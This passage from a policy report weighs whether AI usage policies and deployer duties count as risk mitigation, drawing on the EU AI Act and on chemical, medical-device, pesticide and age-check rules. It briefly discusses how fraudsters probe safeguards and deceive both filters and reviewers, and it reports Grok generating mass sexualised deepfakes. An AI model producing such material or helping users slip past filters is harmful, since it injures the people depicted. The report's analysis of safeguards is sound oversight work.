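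The deployers of the romantic GPTs more clearly lacked a motive to comply. Some of these GPTs played the role of a partner and used affectionate language that the ordinary model did not, and some linked to outside services offering similar chatbots. Reminding the deployers of the rule would probably not have changed much, since the banned use was the purpose of the product.

Rodriguez and colleagues sent OpenAI their evidence. OpenAI replied five days later, expressed interest and directed them to a public form that required a separate report for each GPT, which was impractical for so many. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs were no longer in the store. Writing and judging the requests for all 782 GPTs cost $10.06, or just over one cent per GPT. A company that runs a store could afford to repeat such a test every week, so cost does not explain the lack of systematic checks.

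Disclosure duties are also not always met. Rodriguez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Carrillo and colleagues, which found that many custom GPTs connect to outside services that collect extensive personal data, often without properly disclosing it in their privacy policies.

Tests of this kind can check only duties that affect what the product shows its users. They could reveal that an AI notice is missing or that a symptom checker sends a diagnosis within seconds, before any doctor could have read it, but not whether a review was careful. No comparable study appears to have measured how often deployers carry out the human review that their contracts require.

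### Contractual and legal duties

Governments can impose similar duties directly. Article 26 of the EU's 2024 AI Act sets out what deployers must do with systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants.

| | Anthropic's terms and usage policy | Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | A qualified person reviews each high-risk recommendation before use | The deployer assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
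| Disclosure | The individual learns that AI produced the advice or contributed to the decision | In areas such as hiring and credit, the deployer tells people that it uses the system in decisions about them |
| Incidents | Anthropic asks users to report harmful outputs | The deployer must report serious incidents to the system's provider and the authorities |
| Sanction | Warning, limits on use, suspension or termination | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
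| Start | 12 November 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

Anthropic's rule is stricter about review, because Article 26 does not generally require a person to check every output. Article 26 is stricter about reporting, and also requires deployers to keep any automatic system logs under their control for at least six months. Anthropic can enforce its own rule, while regulators can enforce Article 26. A developer that suspends a clinic loses a paying customer, a financial deterrent that regulators do not face when they fine one.

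Contractual and legal duties can reinforce each other. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to follow the instructions that come with a high-risk system. If a software firm copies Anthropic's review clause into the instructions for a hiring tool, an employer in the EU that skips the review could be breaking the law as well as a contract. If the firm leaves the clause out, this legal duty doesn't cover it, because the employer has to follow the firm's instructions rather than Anthropic's.

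Almost no inspection data exists for either. No regulator has inspected compliance with Article 26, because its duties do not yet apply. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules in June 2026. They doubt that governments have the technical expertise to supervise AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human involvement. They also argue that the Act's division of responsibility between national authorities and the EU's AI Office could delay action. Inspections may therefore remain rare even after the rules take effect.

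Developers could have collected their own data under their contracts, but they do not appear to publish any on human review. The data they receive may be of little use for checking it. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers on Google's Vertex AI, the company received data to monitor compliance, such as the volume of each customer's use, but not the content. A sudden rise in volume might suggest that a customer had resold its access, but it would not show whether the customer carried out human review.

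Until such data exists, a legal duty is a reason to expect somewhat better compliance than under a contract alone, but it doesn't show how well deployers actually comply. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the AI Act's oversight provisions are a poor fit for agents, which companies use because they work without constant supervision. If an agent takes 300 steps to complete a task, a duty to oversee it doesn't specify which steps a person should check.

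### How Microsoft learned of a breach

Even a company with considerable resources and a clear contract can miss a serious breach by a large customer. In August 2025, the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* jointly reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The system had reportedly been in use since 2022. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

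Microsoft had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its services. In May 2025, after earlier press reports and employee protests, it announced that an internal assessment and an external review had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. In the same statement, it acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices.

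After the August report, Microsoft commissioned a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The reviewers examined Microsoft's records, including its accounts, internal documents and staff messages, but not the customer's files. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the reviewers had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry but continued to provide other services to Israel, including cybersecurity.

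Smith thanked the *Guardian* and said its journalists had information that Microsoft could not access, partly because of its privacy commitments to customers. Those commitments had protected the surveillance archive just as they protect a hospital's records. Microsoft might have found some of the evidence in its own records earlier, but it did not know what to look for until the leak.

The contract still gave Microsoft grounds to act without a court order, but Microsoft acted about three years after the system reportedly began operating. The *Guardian* also reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Enforcement therefore ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance but may not have reduced the amount of surveillance.

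The May announcement is the more useful warning for anyone writing a risk case. Microsoft had asked whether the customer complied, hired outsiders to check, and found no violations. Such a finding does little to show compliance if the reviewers cannot see the relevant evidence.

### How the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits

In early 2026, the Pentagon openly objected to Anthropic's rules for using Claude. It had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to TechTarget, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use for what it broadly called "defense operations".

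ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) records that on 27 February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security because the company would not remove the two restrictions. Governments normally use such labels for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. The entry lists federal and defence contractors among those affected, so the designation threatened Anthropic's business with other companies as well as with the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

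The dispute covered much less than Anthropic's published policy, which bans nearly all work on weapons and many kinds of surveillance. This suggests that the company had already relaxed other restrictions for the Pentagon, which its policy lets it do for government customers.

The two limits led a customer to reveal that it would not accept them, without Anthropic having to detect anything. For Anthropic's own risk case, ending the partnership removes most of the risk that this customer would use Claude for either purpose.

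The effect on the public is less certain. TechTarget reports that the department later formed partnerships with "more accommodating providers like OpenAI", and the effect depends on the terms of those agreements and how they are enforced. If one of these providers allowed what Anthropic had refused, the same harm could occur with its model. Anthropic's refusal may have helped to establish a norm if the providers instead insisted on similar limits in practice.

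The episode also shows that a developer can lose a lot by enforcing its rules against a powerful customer. Suspending a small software firm might lose a developer a few thousand dollars, but Anthropic's refusal put a very large contract and its standing with other customers at risk. An assessor who relies on enforcement in a risk case should not assume that the developer will be equally willing to act against both. The developer's record with large customers is better evidence of that willingness than the number of small accounts it has closed.

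### Giving deployers a reason to comply

Suspension works only if the developer discovers a breach. A conditional indemnity avoids part of this problem by offering the deployer protection that it can claim only if it has followed the rules.

In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its Copilot assistants if someone sued them for copyright infringement over the output, and to pay any judgment or settlement. It soon extended the promise to companies that build products on OpenAI's models through Azure, as long as they apply safeguards that Microsoft specifies. For example, they must instruct the model not to infringe copyright, switch on certain filters and test the product for copied material. They must also keep the test report and give it to Microsoft if they make a claim.

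The condition requires the deployer to show that it complied, whereas under an ordinary usage rule the developer has to show that the deployer broke it. This gives the deployer a reason to keep good records even if nobody inspects them.

The indemnity gives a deployer more reason to comply when it fears a large or likely claim. Suppose the safeguards cost a company $20,000 a year and it sees a 1% annual chance of a $5 million copyright claim. The indemnity is worth about $50,000 a year, more than the safeguards cost. If it puts the chance at 0.2%, the indemnity is worth only $10,000, and the company may prefer to risk the claim. A company building illegal products would gain nothing from the offer, because it would probably not want to hand over its records.

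The indemnity, like OpenAI's similar promise to its API customers, only shifts liability. The filter is what prevents infringement, so a risk case should credit the filter and treat the indemnity as a reason to expect more deployers to switch it on. Microsoft would still need to find out how many do. It can see some settings on its own service, but it receives the test reports only from customers who make a claim. A covered company might also take less care over infringements that the required safeguards miss, because it no longer expects to pay for them.

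A developer could try the same approach with the clinician clause by covering a clinic's malpractice claims only if the clinic kept a record of each review. Clinics have good reason to fear such claims, so the offer could persuade some of them to pay for the clinician's time. But a doctor who clicked "approved" on every screen would also produce a complete record. The developer could also have the software occasionally insert known errors, in test cases that never reach a patient, and pay only if the clinic's reviewers had caught most of them.

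## How other safety fields decide whether instructions and user duties count

Other industries faced this question long before AI developers did. A chemical plant relies on an operator to respond to an alarm, and a pesticide maker relies on farmers to follow the label. Engineers and regulators have written rules on when risk assessors may assume that people will do these things.

### Operators in chemical plants

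Chemical plants and refineries use layer of protection analysis, a simplified way to estimate how often an accident will happen. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001) is the standard guide. An analyst takes one scenario, such as a vessel bursting, estimates how often the fault that starts it occurs, and multiplies that frequency by each barrier's probability of failure on demand, the chance that the barrier fails when needed.

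According to Primatech, a process safety consultancy, a barrier must at least be effective, independent and auditable to count in the calculation. An effective barrier can stop the accident in time. An independent barrier does not fail for the same reason as another barrier or the equipment that caused the problem. An auditable barrier is one that someone can confirm works from tests or records. Another consultancy, the Process Improvement Institute (2011), adds that the plant must keep the barrier in working order and prove the failure probability it claims for it.

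The same safeguard can count as a barrier in one scenario but not in another. An operator who watches a pressure gauge is a barrier against a stuck valve, but not against an accident that begins when that gauge sticks.

Suppose a control fault raises the pressure in a vessel to a dangerous level once every ten years. A relief valve should release the pressure, and an operator should shut off the feed when an alarm sounds. The table compares the result if the analyst credits the operator with a failure probability of 0.1 with the result if the analyst gives no credit and so assumes the operator always fails.

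| | Operator credited | No credit |
|---|---|---|
| Control faults per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability that the relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability that the operator fails | 0.1 | 1 |
| Burst vessels per year | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The vessel bursts on average once in 10,000 years with credit and once in 1,000 years without it. A company that has set its limit at once in 10,000 years would therefore need another barrier, such as an automatic shutdown, only without credit.

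The 0.01 for the relief valve comes from a corrected table for the guide, published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), and assumes that the valve is adequately designed, inspected and maintained. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes the 0.1 for the operator as typical "in a well designed system". HSE considers a different figure where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and monitors the results. Even the ordinary 0.1 therefore applies to an operator whom the company has equipped to respond, and a written instruction alone would not justify it.

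The French industrial safety institute INERIS breaks the operator's task into steps, including obtaining the information and working out what to do. It also considers response time. An operator who needs 15 minutes to notice an alarm, diagnose the fault and close a valve cannot serve as a barrier against an accident that develops in 10 minutes.

The Process Improvement Institute reports that some companies give no credit for human action as a safeguard, partly because human error is hard to estimate and to measure at a particular site. An operator who fails one time in ten would still pass 29 drills in a row about 5% of the time, so a plant needs roughly that many consecutive successes to be reasonably confident that the failure probability is no higher than 0.1. It would need about 300 to be equally confident that the probability is no higher than 0.01. Operators may also do better in a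 drill they expect than in a real emergency at night.

Giving no credit avoids this work and the risk of overconfidence. But the company may pay for an automatic shutdown it does not need, and its risk estimate will be the same whether it trains its operators well or badly.

### Warnings on medical devices

Makers of medical devices follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing risk. It ranks three kinds of measure, which the Johner Institute's *ISO 14971:2012 (Anhang ZA)* lists in order as inherent safety, protective measures and information. The maker of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's bloodstream, would first try to make an overdose impossible by design. It would then add an alarm for overdoses that could still occur, and finally warn nurses about any remaining danger. Warnings come last because, unlike a safer design, they protect patients only if the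 nurse reads, understands and acts on them.

In 2012, the European edition of the standard went further and gave warnings no credit for reducing risk. The change was in annexes describing where the standard fell short of EU law; the requirements themselves stayed the same, as BSI's *EN ISO 14971:2012* explains. According to the certification company LRQA, manufacturers could not "attribute any additional risk reduction" to information for users, so adding a label or warning could not by itself lower a risk score.

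Suppose the pump would cause 100 dangerous overdoses in a million uses. A better design prevents 80 and an alarm prevents another 10. If a warning prevents 4 of the remaining 10, 6 overdoses still occur, but under the 2012 position the manufacturer had to record 10.

This position rested on the wording of EU law, not on studies of whether warnings work. The medical devices directive required manufacturers to tell users about residual risks, those left after other measures. According to the annex, it followed that this information could not reduce the risks any further. LRQA notes that manufacturers had to apply all available control measures, even after the first or second had made the risk acceptable, unless a further measure would not improve safety. A manufacturer could therefore have to write a warning without being allowed to count it as reducing risk, which is reasonable when nobody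 knows how well the warning works.

The annexes caused a wider dispute about how far manufacturers had to reduce risk, because they called for reduction "as far as possible", without regard to cost. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group (2017), which represents organisations that certify devices for the EU market, objected that under a strict reading manufacturers would not know where to stop. It warned that patients might lose access to safe and affordable devices.

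Giving safety information no credit for reducing risk also produces odd results when the hazard is part of how the device works. An MRI scanner needs a powerful magnet, which can be dangerous to a patient with certain implants. Hospitals prevent most of these accidents by following instructions to screen patients first. A risk estimate that gave those instructions no credit would be accurate only for a hospital that screened nobody.

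The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which replaced the directive, lists safety information and, where appropriate, training as the third way to control risk. It puts the duty to disclose residual risks in a separate sentence, which distinguishes an instruction for a nurse to follow from a statement that some danger remains. Standards bodies have also replaced the 2012 edition, and BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended* notice describes the annexes added in 2021.

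Manufacturers can now count safety information as reducing risk, but ISO 14971 requires them to verify that each control measure is effective. The pump's maker could claim the 4 prevented overdoses if nurses who had the warning made fewer mistakes in a realistic test, but not just because the warning was in the manual.

### Protective equipment for workers

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has repeatedly changed its position on user compliance. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, it decides whether a chemical poses an "unreasonable risk", which for workers can depend on whether they wear respirators and gloves.

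After Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 2016, EPA assumed in its first ten chemical risk evaluations that workplaces had protective measures and that workers followed them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*. In 2021, EPA stopped assuming that workers always wear protective equipment, and it later wrote this approach into *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024). In September 2025, under a new administration, EPA proposed to consider available information on how workplaces use such equipment.

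EPA said it made the 2021 change because assuming that workers use protective equipment "could lead to an underestimation of the risk to workers" (quoted in American Industrial Hygiene Association [AIHA], 2025). Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco agreed, arguing in comments on the 2025 proposal that workers often lack adequate equipment and asking EPA not to consider it at all (UCSF PRHE, 2025). AIHA disagreed in its own comments, calling it unrealistic to start from a workplace with no protective measures or safety programme.

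Whether a workshop is judged safe can depend on assuming that workers wear their respirators. Suppose the air contains 100 parts per million of a solvent, the safe limit is 20, and a respirator removes 90% of it. Workers breathe 10 parts per million if they all wear respirators, which is within the limit, but 100 if none of them do, which is five times the limit.

If 70% of workers wear respirators and breathe 10 parts per million, while the other 30% breathe 100, the average exposure is 37 parts per million. Reporting only that average would hide the fact that some workers are protected and others are in serious danger.

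The dispute reached court over methylene chloride, a widely used solvent. In 2020, EPA examined 53 uses on the assumption that workers wore adequate protective equipment and still found an unreasonable risk in 47 of them, so the assumption could have changed the finding for at most six uses. In 2022, EPA replaced that determination with one that judged the chemical as a whole and did not assume that workers wore protective equipment. Its 2024 rule banned 40 uses and set strict limits on the other 13.

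On 15 September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down both the 2022 determination and the 2024 rule in *East Fork Enterprises v EPA*. Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride* (2026) quotes the court calling protective equipment "plainly a critical 'condition' or 'circumstance'" of the solvent's use. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026) describes a narrower holding, that EPA must consider equipment if substantial evidence shows that workers use it. Commenters had supplied such evidence, and EPA could not set it aside to be cautious.

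The ruling does not entitle EPA to assume that everyone complies. Good records from large manufacturers, for instance, would be little evidence of compliance at a small workshop that strips furniture. In draft evaluations of two other solvents, EPA has asked for information about whether and how workers use equipment. National Law Review's *EPA Releases Draft Risk Evaluations for trans-1,2-Dichloroethylene and 1,2-Dichloropropane* (2026) reports this request for trans-1,2-dichloroethylene.

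EPA's 2024 procedures conflict with the ruling, which is binding only in the Fifth Circuit, but they remain in place for now. On 4 November 2026, EPA sent a replacement to the White House budget office, where it was still under review on 23 November, according to Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026). The new rule would make EPA assess each use separately and change how it considers protective measures.

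### Pesticide labels that farmers could not follow

The EPA has also lost a case for relying too heavily on users. Pesticide labels have more legal force than an AI developer's usage policy, because US law prohibits using a pesticide in a way its label does not allow. Farmers still do not always follow the labels.

Dicamba is a weedkiller that can drift onto neighbouring land and damage crops, trees and gardens. EPA approved less volatile versions for use on soybeans and cotton that tolerate the chemical, with label restrictions intended to limit drift. In 2018, it extended its approval of three products, made by Bayer, Corteva and BASF. The Ninth Circuit overturned those decisions in *National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020).

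In 2024, a lower court summarised that ruling in *Center for Biological Diversity et al v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. EPA had approved the products on the assumption that farmers would follow the label, despite evidence that the instructions were "difficult if not impossible" to follow. It had not accounted for substantial non-compliance or the resulting extra drift, and had overlooked the pressure on neighbouring farmers to buy dicamba-tolerant crops in self-defence.

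Adding restrictions to a pesticide label can make it harder to obey. Suppose a label has four conditions on wind, rain, temperature and time of day, and each is met during 60% of hours. If the conditions are independent, all four are met in only 13% of hours. A farmer who cannot spray every field in those hours must break the rules or leave some weeds. An assessor who counted each new restriction as a reduction in drift could lower the risk estimate while compliance got worse.

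The decision caused immediate trouble for farmers because it came in June, when many had already planted their crops and bought the weedkiller. EPA let them use what they had until the end of July.

In the dicamba and methylene chloride cases, the courts found that EPA's decisions lacked substantial evidence. EPA was too lenient on dicamba because it gave too little weight to evidence that users were breaking the rules, and too strict on methylene chloride because it gave too little weight to evidence that workers were protecting themselves.

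### Age checks on websites

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that allow pornography, and some that allow other material especially harmful to children, to use "highly effective" age checks. Under section 230, asking users to declare their own age does not count as age verification or age estimation, so these services cannot rely on it alone, however few children they expect to lie.

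Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, also says in its 2025 guidance that a website cannot meet the duty with a term requiring users to be at least 18, or with a payment method that is open to children, such as a debit card. Methods that may qualify include matching a user's face to a photo ID, estimating age from a facial image and confirming age through a bank. Each must be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair in practice.

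The UK rule excludes self-declaration because a child can easily lie and get immediate access. Ofcom research published in 2022 found that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had a stated age of 18 or over. The other two-thirds did not, so asking for a birth date may still keep some children out. But the rule sets a minimum standard and includes no estimate of how well weaker measures work, so a website could be in breach even with good evidence that its age question turned away 20% of children.

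Critics object that effective checks require adults to give up sensitive information. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that a breach at a supplier might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity documents, collected to review appeals about age. Users can also evade the checks with virtual private networks, which can make them appear to be in another country. Demand for these networks rose sharply in the UK when the main child safety duties took effect in July 2025. Some of the new demand probably came from adults protecting their privacy, so the rise does not show how many children evaded the checks.

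### What to assume when evidence is missing

All four fields now distinguish between giving people an instruction and knowing that it works. A plant must validate its operator's response, and a device maker must verify that its warning is effective. US courts required the EPA to address evidence of what workers and farmers actually do. The UK has decided in advance that self-declared age, contractual bans on children and payment methods open to children do not count as effective age checks.

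The fields disagree about what to assume when nobody has good evidence. Under HSE's typical figure, a plant can credit an operator in a well-designed system, while some companies assume that the operator will always fail. EPA first assumed compliance, then disregarded it, and is now moving towards a case-by-case approach. European device rules once gave no credit to warnings, however well they worked, and the UK still treats self-declared age the same way.

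A fixed rule that instructions and user duties get no credit for reducing risk is simple to apply and hard to manipulate. It works well when a service asks users their age, because so many have a reason to lie and better checks exist. It is a poor fit for MRI scanners, since trained staff have good reason to follow the instructions and nobody can design the hazard away. Judging each case on its evidence gives a more accurate estimate, but the companies that want the credit often control the evidence. The EU's AI Act ranks measures for high-risk systems in much the same order as ISO 14971. This ranking shows which measures to try first, but not how much credit a warning should get.

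Fraudsters who misuse AI can search for the weakest barrier, a difficulty mostly absent from chemical plants. If a barrier fails one time in ten and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. After that, the fraudster can repeat the method or sell it to others. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two barriers can also underestimate the chance that both fail, because the same false story might deceive both an automated filter and a human reviewer. Among the four fields, age checks are the closest parallel to this kind of misuse, since some users try to defeat them. Careless deployers are more like farmers given a label with impractical instructions.

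The other difficulty is the lack of measured failure rates. Even for relief valves, which engineers have used and inspected for decades, AIChE gives published failure probabilities ranging from 0.1 to 0.00001. No comparable figures appear to exist for the reviews that AI developers require of deployers. The clinician clause in the original example would have a failure probability of 0.64, because clinicians catch 90% of the errors they review but compliance is assumed to be only 40%. HSE's figure of 0.1 would fit the clause only if compliance were complete.

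## What AI laws and regulators accept

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would limit a company's ability to use its terms of service to keep an AI system out of the EU AI Act's high-risk category, which brings extra duties. Under paragraph 12, "merely asserting" that the terms exclude high-risk uses is not enough if the company's presentation, examples or product positioning promote them.

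The guidelines show how the Commission interprets the Act, but they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Much of what regulators have written about usage policies is also non-binding guidance, and the binding laws mention usage policies only briefly.

### When an exclusion counts

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. The AI Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, whether it developed the underlying model or built on someone else's. Because the Act's definition of intended purpose includes sales material, an advertisement can undermine a clause in the terms even without the guidelines.

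Suppose three companies sell office assistants that can rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. The first company's terms ban using the assistant for hiring, but its advertising video shows the assistant shortlisting candidates. The second promotes its assistant for any office task and never mentions hiring. The third bans use for hiring in its terms, repeats the limit in its instructions and sales material, and offers no hiring features. Under paragraph 12, the first two systems would be high-risk and the third probably would not.

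The third company's exclusion changes the legal category of its system, but it doesn't show how many employers comply with it. Some may still use the assistant to rank applicants. The Act calls this reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning a use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Providers must assess such misuse only if their systems are high-risk, and the third company's is not. An exclusion can therefore remove a company's duty to assess how often customers ignore it, although anyone writing a risk case for the assistant still needs that information.

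Paragraph 12 could also discourage providers from setting useful conditions. Anthropic's usage policy allows Claude to contribute to hiring decisions if a qualified person reviews its recommendations. On a literal reading, such a clause does not exclude hiring, so the provider might have to treat the assistant as high-risk. A provider could try to avoid this by banning use in hiring instead, but an employer that ignored the ban would then have no instructions for using the assistant safely. The consistency requirement limits this tactic, because the provider would also have to stop marketing the assistant for hiring.

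The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines even though they are not binding (*EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*). The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), but none appears to have been published by early December. The high-risk rules do not start to apply until December 2027, so paragraph 12 has not yet determined how any product is regulated.

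### Terms that move duties to another company

Article 25 of the AI Act covers companies that change what a system is for. If a software firm sells another company's assistant as a hiring tool, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. The same happens to a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on one, although a contract can divide the duties differently in the case of rebranding. In each case, the original company no longer counts as the provider of that specific system.

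*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended this article in July 2026. Under the new text, the original provider must help its successor, including by supplying technical documentation, warnings about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

Such a term has a definite legal effect, but its effect on harm is uncertain. It may persuade a cautious software firm to choose an assistant whose maker supports its use in hiring. A firm that uses the original assistant anyway has to make the system safe with less information. For example, if the original provider knows that its assistant undervalues applicants with career breaks, this rule does not require it to tell the firm. A risk case that counts the benefit of deterring some firms should also count the added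 risk from firms that go ahead without this information.

The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, but these do not appear to have come out either.

Responsibility for a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, can also shift when its developer excludes the EU market. In non-binding guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission accepts such an exclusion if it is clear and unequivocal and covers both using the model directly in the EU and building it into systems meant for the EU. If a French company ignores the exclusion and puts a product containing the model on the EU market, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider.

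A partial exclusion would probably not be enough. Meta's usage policy for Llama 3.2 withheld rights to its image-reading models from people and companies based in the EU, but it let EU end users use products that others built with those models. Those products could therefore reach the EU market with Meta's permission. Even a complete exclusion only determines who must comply. The French company would have to provide documentation for a model it did not train, and its customers would be no safer unless it could obtain the information needed for that documentation.

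The Commission is stricter when one company wants to rely on another's measures. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and deployers to label deepfakes for people. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) quotes the Commission's final guidelines, under which deployers "cannot rely on the machine-readable marking" to meet their own duty, because viewers cannot see it. The law firm adds that the people most responsible for fraud are the least likely to apply a label. Risk assessors should therefore expect labelling to reduce accidental deception more than deliberate fraud.

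### Design before instructions

For high-risk systems, Article 9 puts risk measures in much the same order as the medical device standard ISO 14971. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then, where appropriate, add controls for risks that it cannot eliminate. Last, it must give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. This order is binding law but will not apply until the high-risk rules do.

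In a hiring tool, a design measure might remove applicants' photographs before the applications reach the model. A control might stop a recruiter from closing a vacancy until they have opened a random sample of the rejected applications. An instruction would only ask the recruiter to read such a sample. A provider that could easily build the control would have trouble justifying the instruction as a substitute.

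Article 9 requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable, and information for deployers is one of the measures that can make it acceptable. But the provider must consider what knowledge, experience and training it can expect from the deployer. An instruction to check the shortlist for statistical bias might work at a bank with a compliance department but would achieve little at a restaurant that hires two people a year.

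The EU AI Act's evidence requirements suit technical measures better than measures that depend on people. Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. Testing a hiring tool this way can show how often the tool ranks a qualified applicant too low, but not whether recruiters will read the rejected applications six months after the sale.

The Act's monitoring rules could fill part of this gap. After a sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance, and some of that data may come from deployers. Regulation 2026/1744 requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The regulation lets the Commission decide whether the template covers how often deployers follow each instruction. If it does, it could produce the compliance figures that developers do not now publish.

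### Banned uses and the Grok episode

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned practices including social scoring and, with limited exceptions, emotion recognition at work. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The Commission issued guidelines on these bans in February 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) describes them as non-binding but useful for their practical examples. The Commission expects providers to exclude prohibited uses in their contracts with deployers, and to have effective and verifiable safeguards against misuse they can reasonably foresee, as far as these are feasible and proportionate.

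Some software detects anger in the voices of people who phone a call centre. An employer could also use it to monitor its staff, which is generally illegal. The provider can forbid this use in the contract and can build the software to analyse only the caller's side of the line. The Commission's approach calls for both measures if the technical one is feasible. The contractual ban still matters when an employer records calls in a way that prevents the software from separating the voices.

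A scandal involving xAI's chatbot Grok led the EU to add another ban. In late December 2025, Grok became able to edit pictures on the social network X. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, describe the "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls that followed. Dalmacija Danas' *Europska unija raspravlja o zabrani AI pornografije* reported that campaigners estimated Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including tens of thousands that depicted minors. The total is rough and includes sexualised pictures without nudity.

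xAI already had a usage policy that banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. In early January, Musk warned that users who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. In the middle of the month, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Nobody knows how many people the policy had deterred, but it plainly left an enormous amount of misuse for the technical measures to prevent.

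EU regulators opened investigations into X under existing laws on online platforms and data protection. Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI-enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* reports that 61 privacy authorities asked for "robust safeguards" in a joint statement. It also reports that when a Dutch newspaper tested a later Grok update, the model seemed to have lost its restraints. If that is right, a developer cannot count a safeguard as mitigation in a new version without testing it again.

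### The ban on intimate deepfakes

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to providers in two situations. In the first, generating such material is the system's intended purpose. In the second, the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". These measures must reliably prevent the material and correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

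A general image generator falls into the second category, so it matters whether a usage policy counts as a safeguard. According to Recital 12 of Regulation 2026/1744, it can. The recital lists "usage restrictions" among the possible measures, alongside cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering content and detecting abuse. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they do not create duties.

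Usage restrictions alone are unlikely to satisfy the ban, because it requires technical safety measures as well as other safeguards. According to the recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned material. A provider would therefore need evidence that a restriction has a large effect.

A hypothetical example shows how much a usage rule might reduce misuse. Suppose users try to make 10,000 banned images a month and succeed 40% of the time. A usage rule prevents a fifth of the attempts, in line with the better results from experiments on other written rules. A filter cuts the success rate to 1%.

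| | Attempts | Success rate | Banned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 |
| Usage rule only | 8,000 | 40% | 3,200 |
| Filter only | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Both | 8,000 | 1% | 80 |

Unlike a provider with only the rule, a provider with the filter can plausibly claim to prevent the material reliably. The rule adds little to the filter, but it could add more if the provider used it to close the accounts of people who repeatedly tried to defeat the filter, because the ban also requires providers to correct misuse.

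For providers that keep control of their systems, for example by offering them through a website, the recital suggests ways to track and report misuse. A developer that has released its weights cannot do this when others run the model on their own computers. The recital therefore makes the release strategy a factor in deciding which corrections are reasonable. Mitigation then depends mostly on measures built into the model before release, such as clean training data and refusals.

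Systems that may lawfully generate intimate images of consenting people should have safeguards that include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. A checkbox saying "I have permission" would probably not meet this standard, because it records the uploader's claim rather than the agreement of the person in the photograph. Websites that ask children to state their own age have the same weakness.

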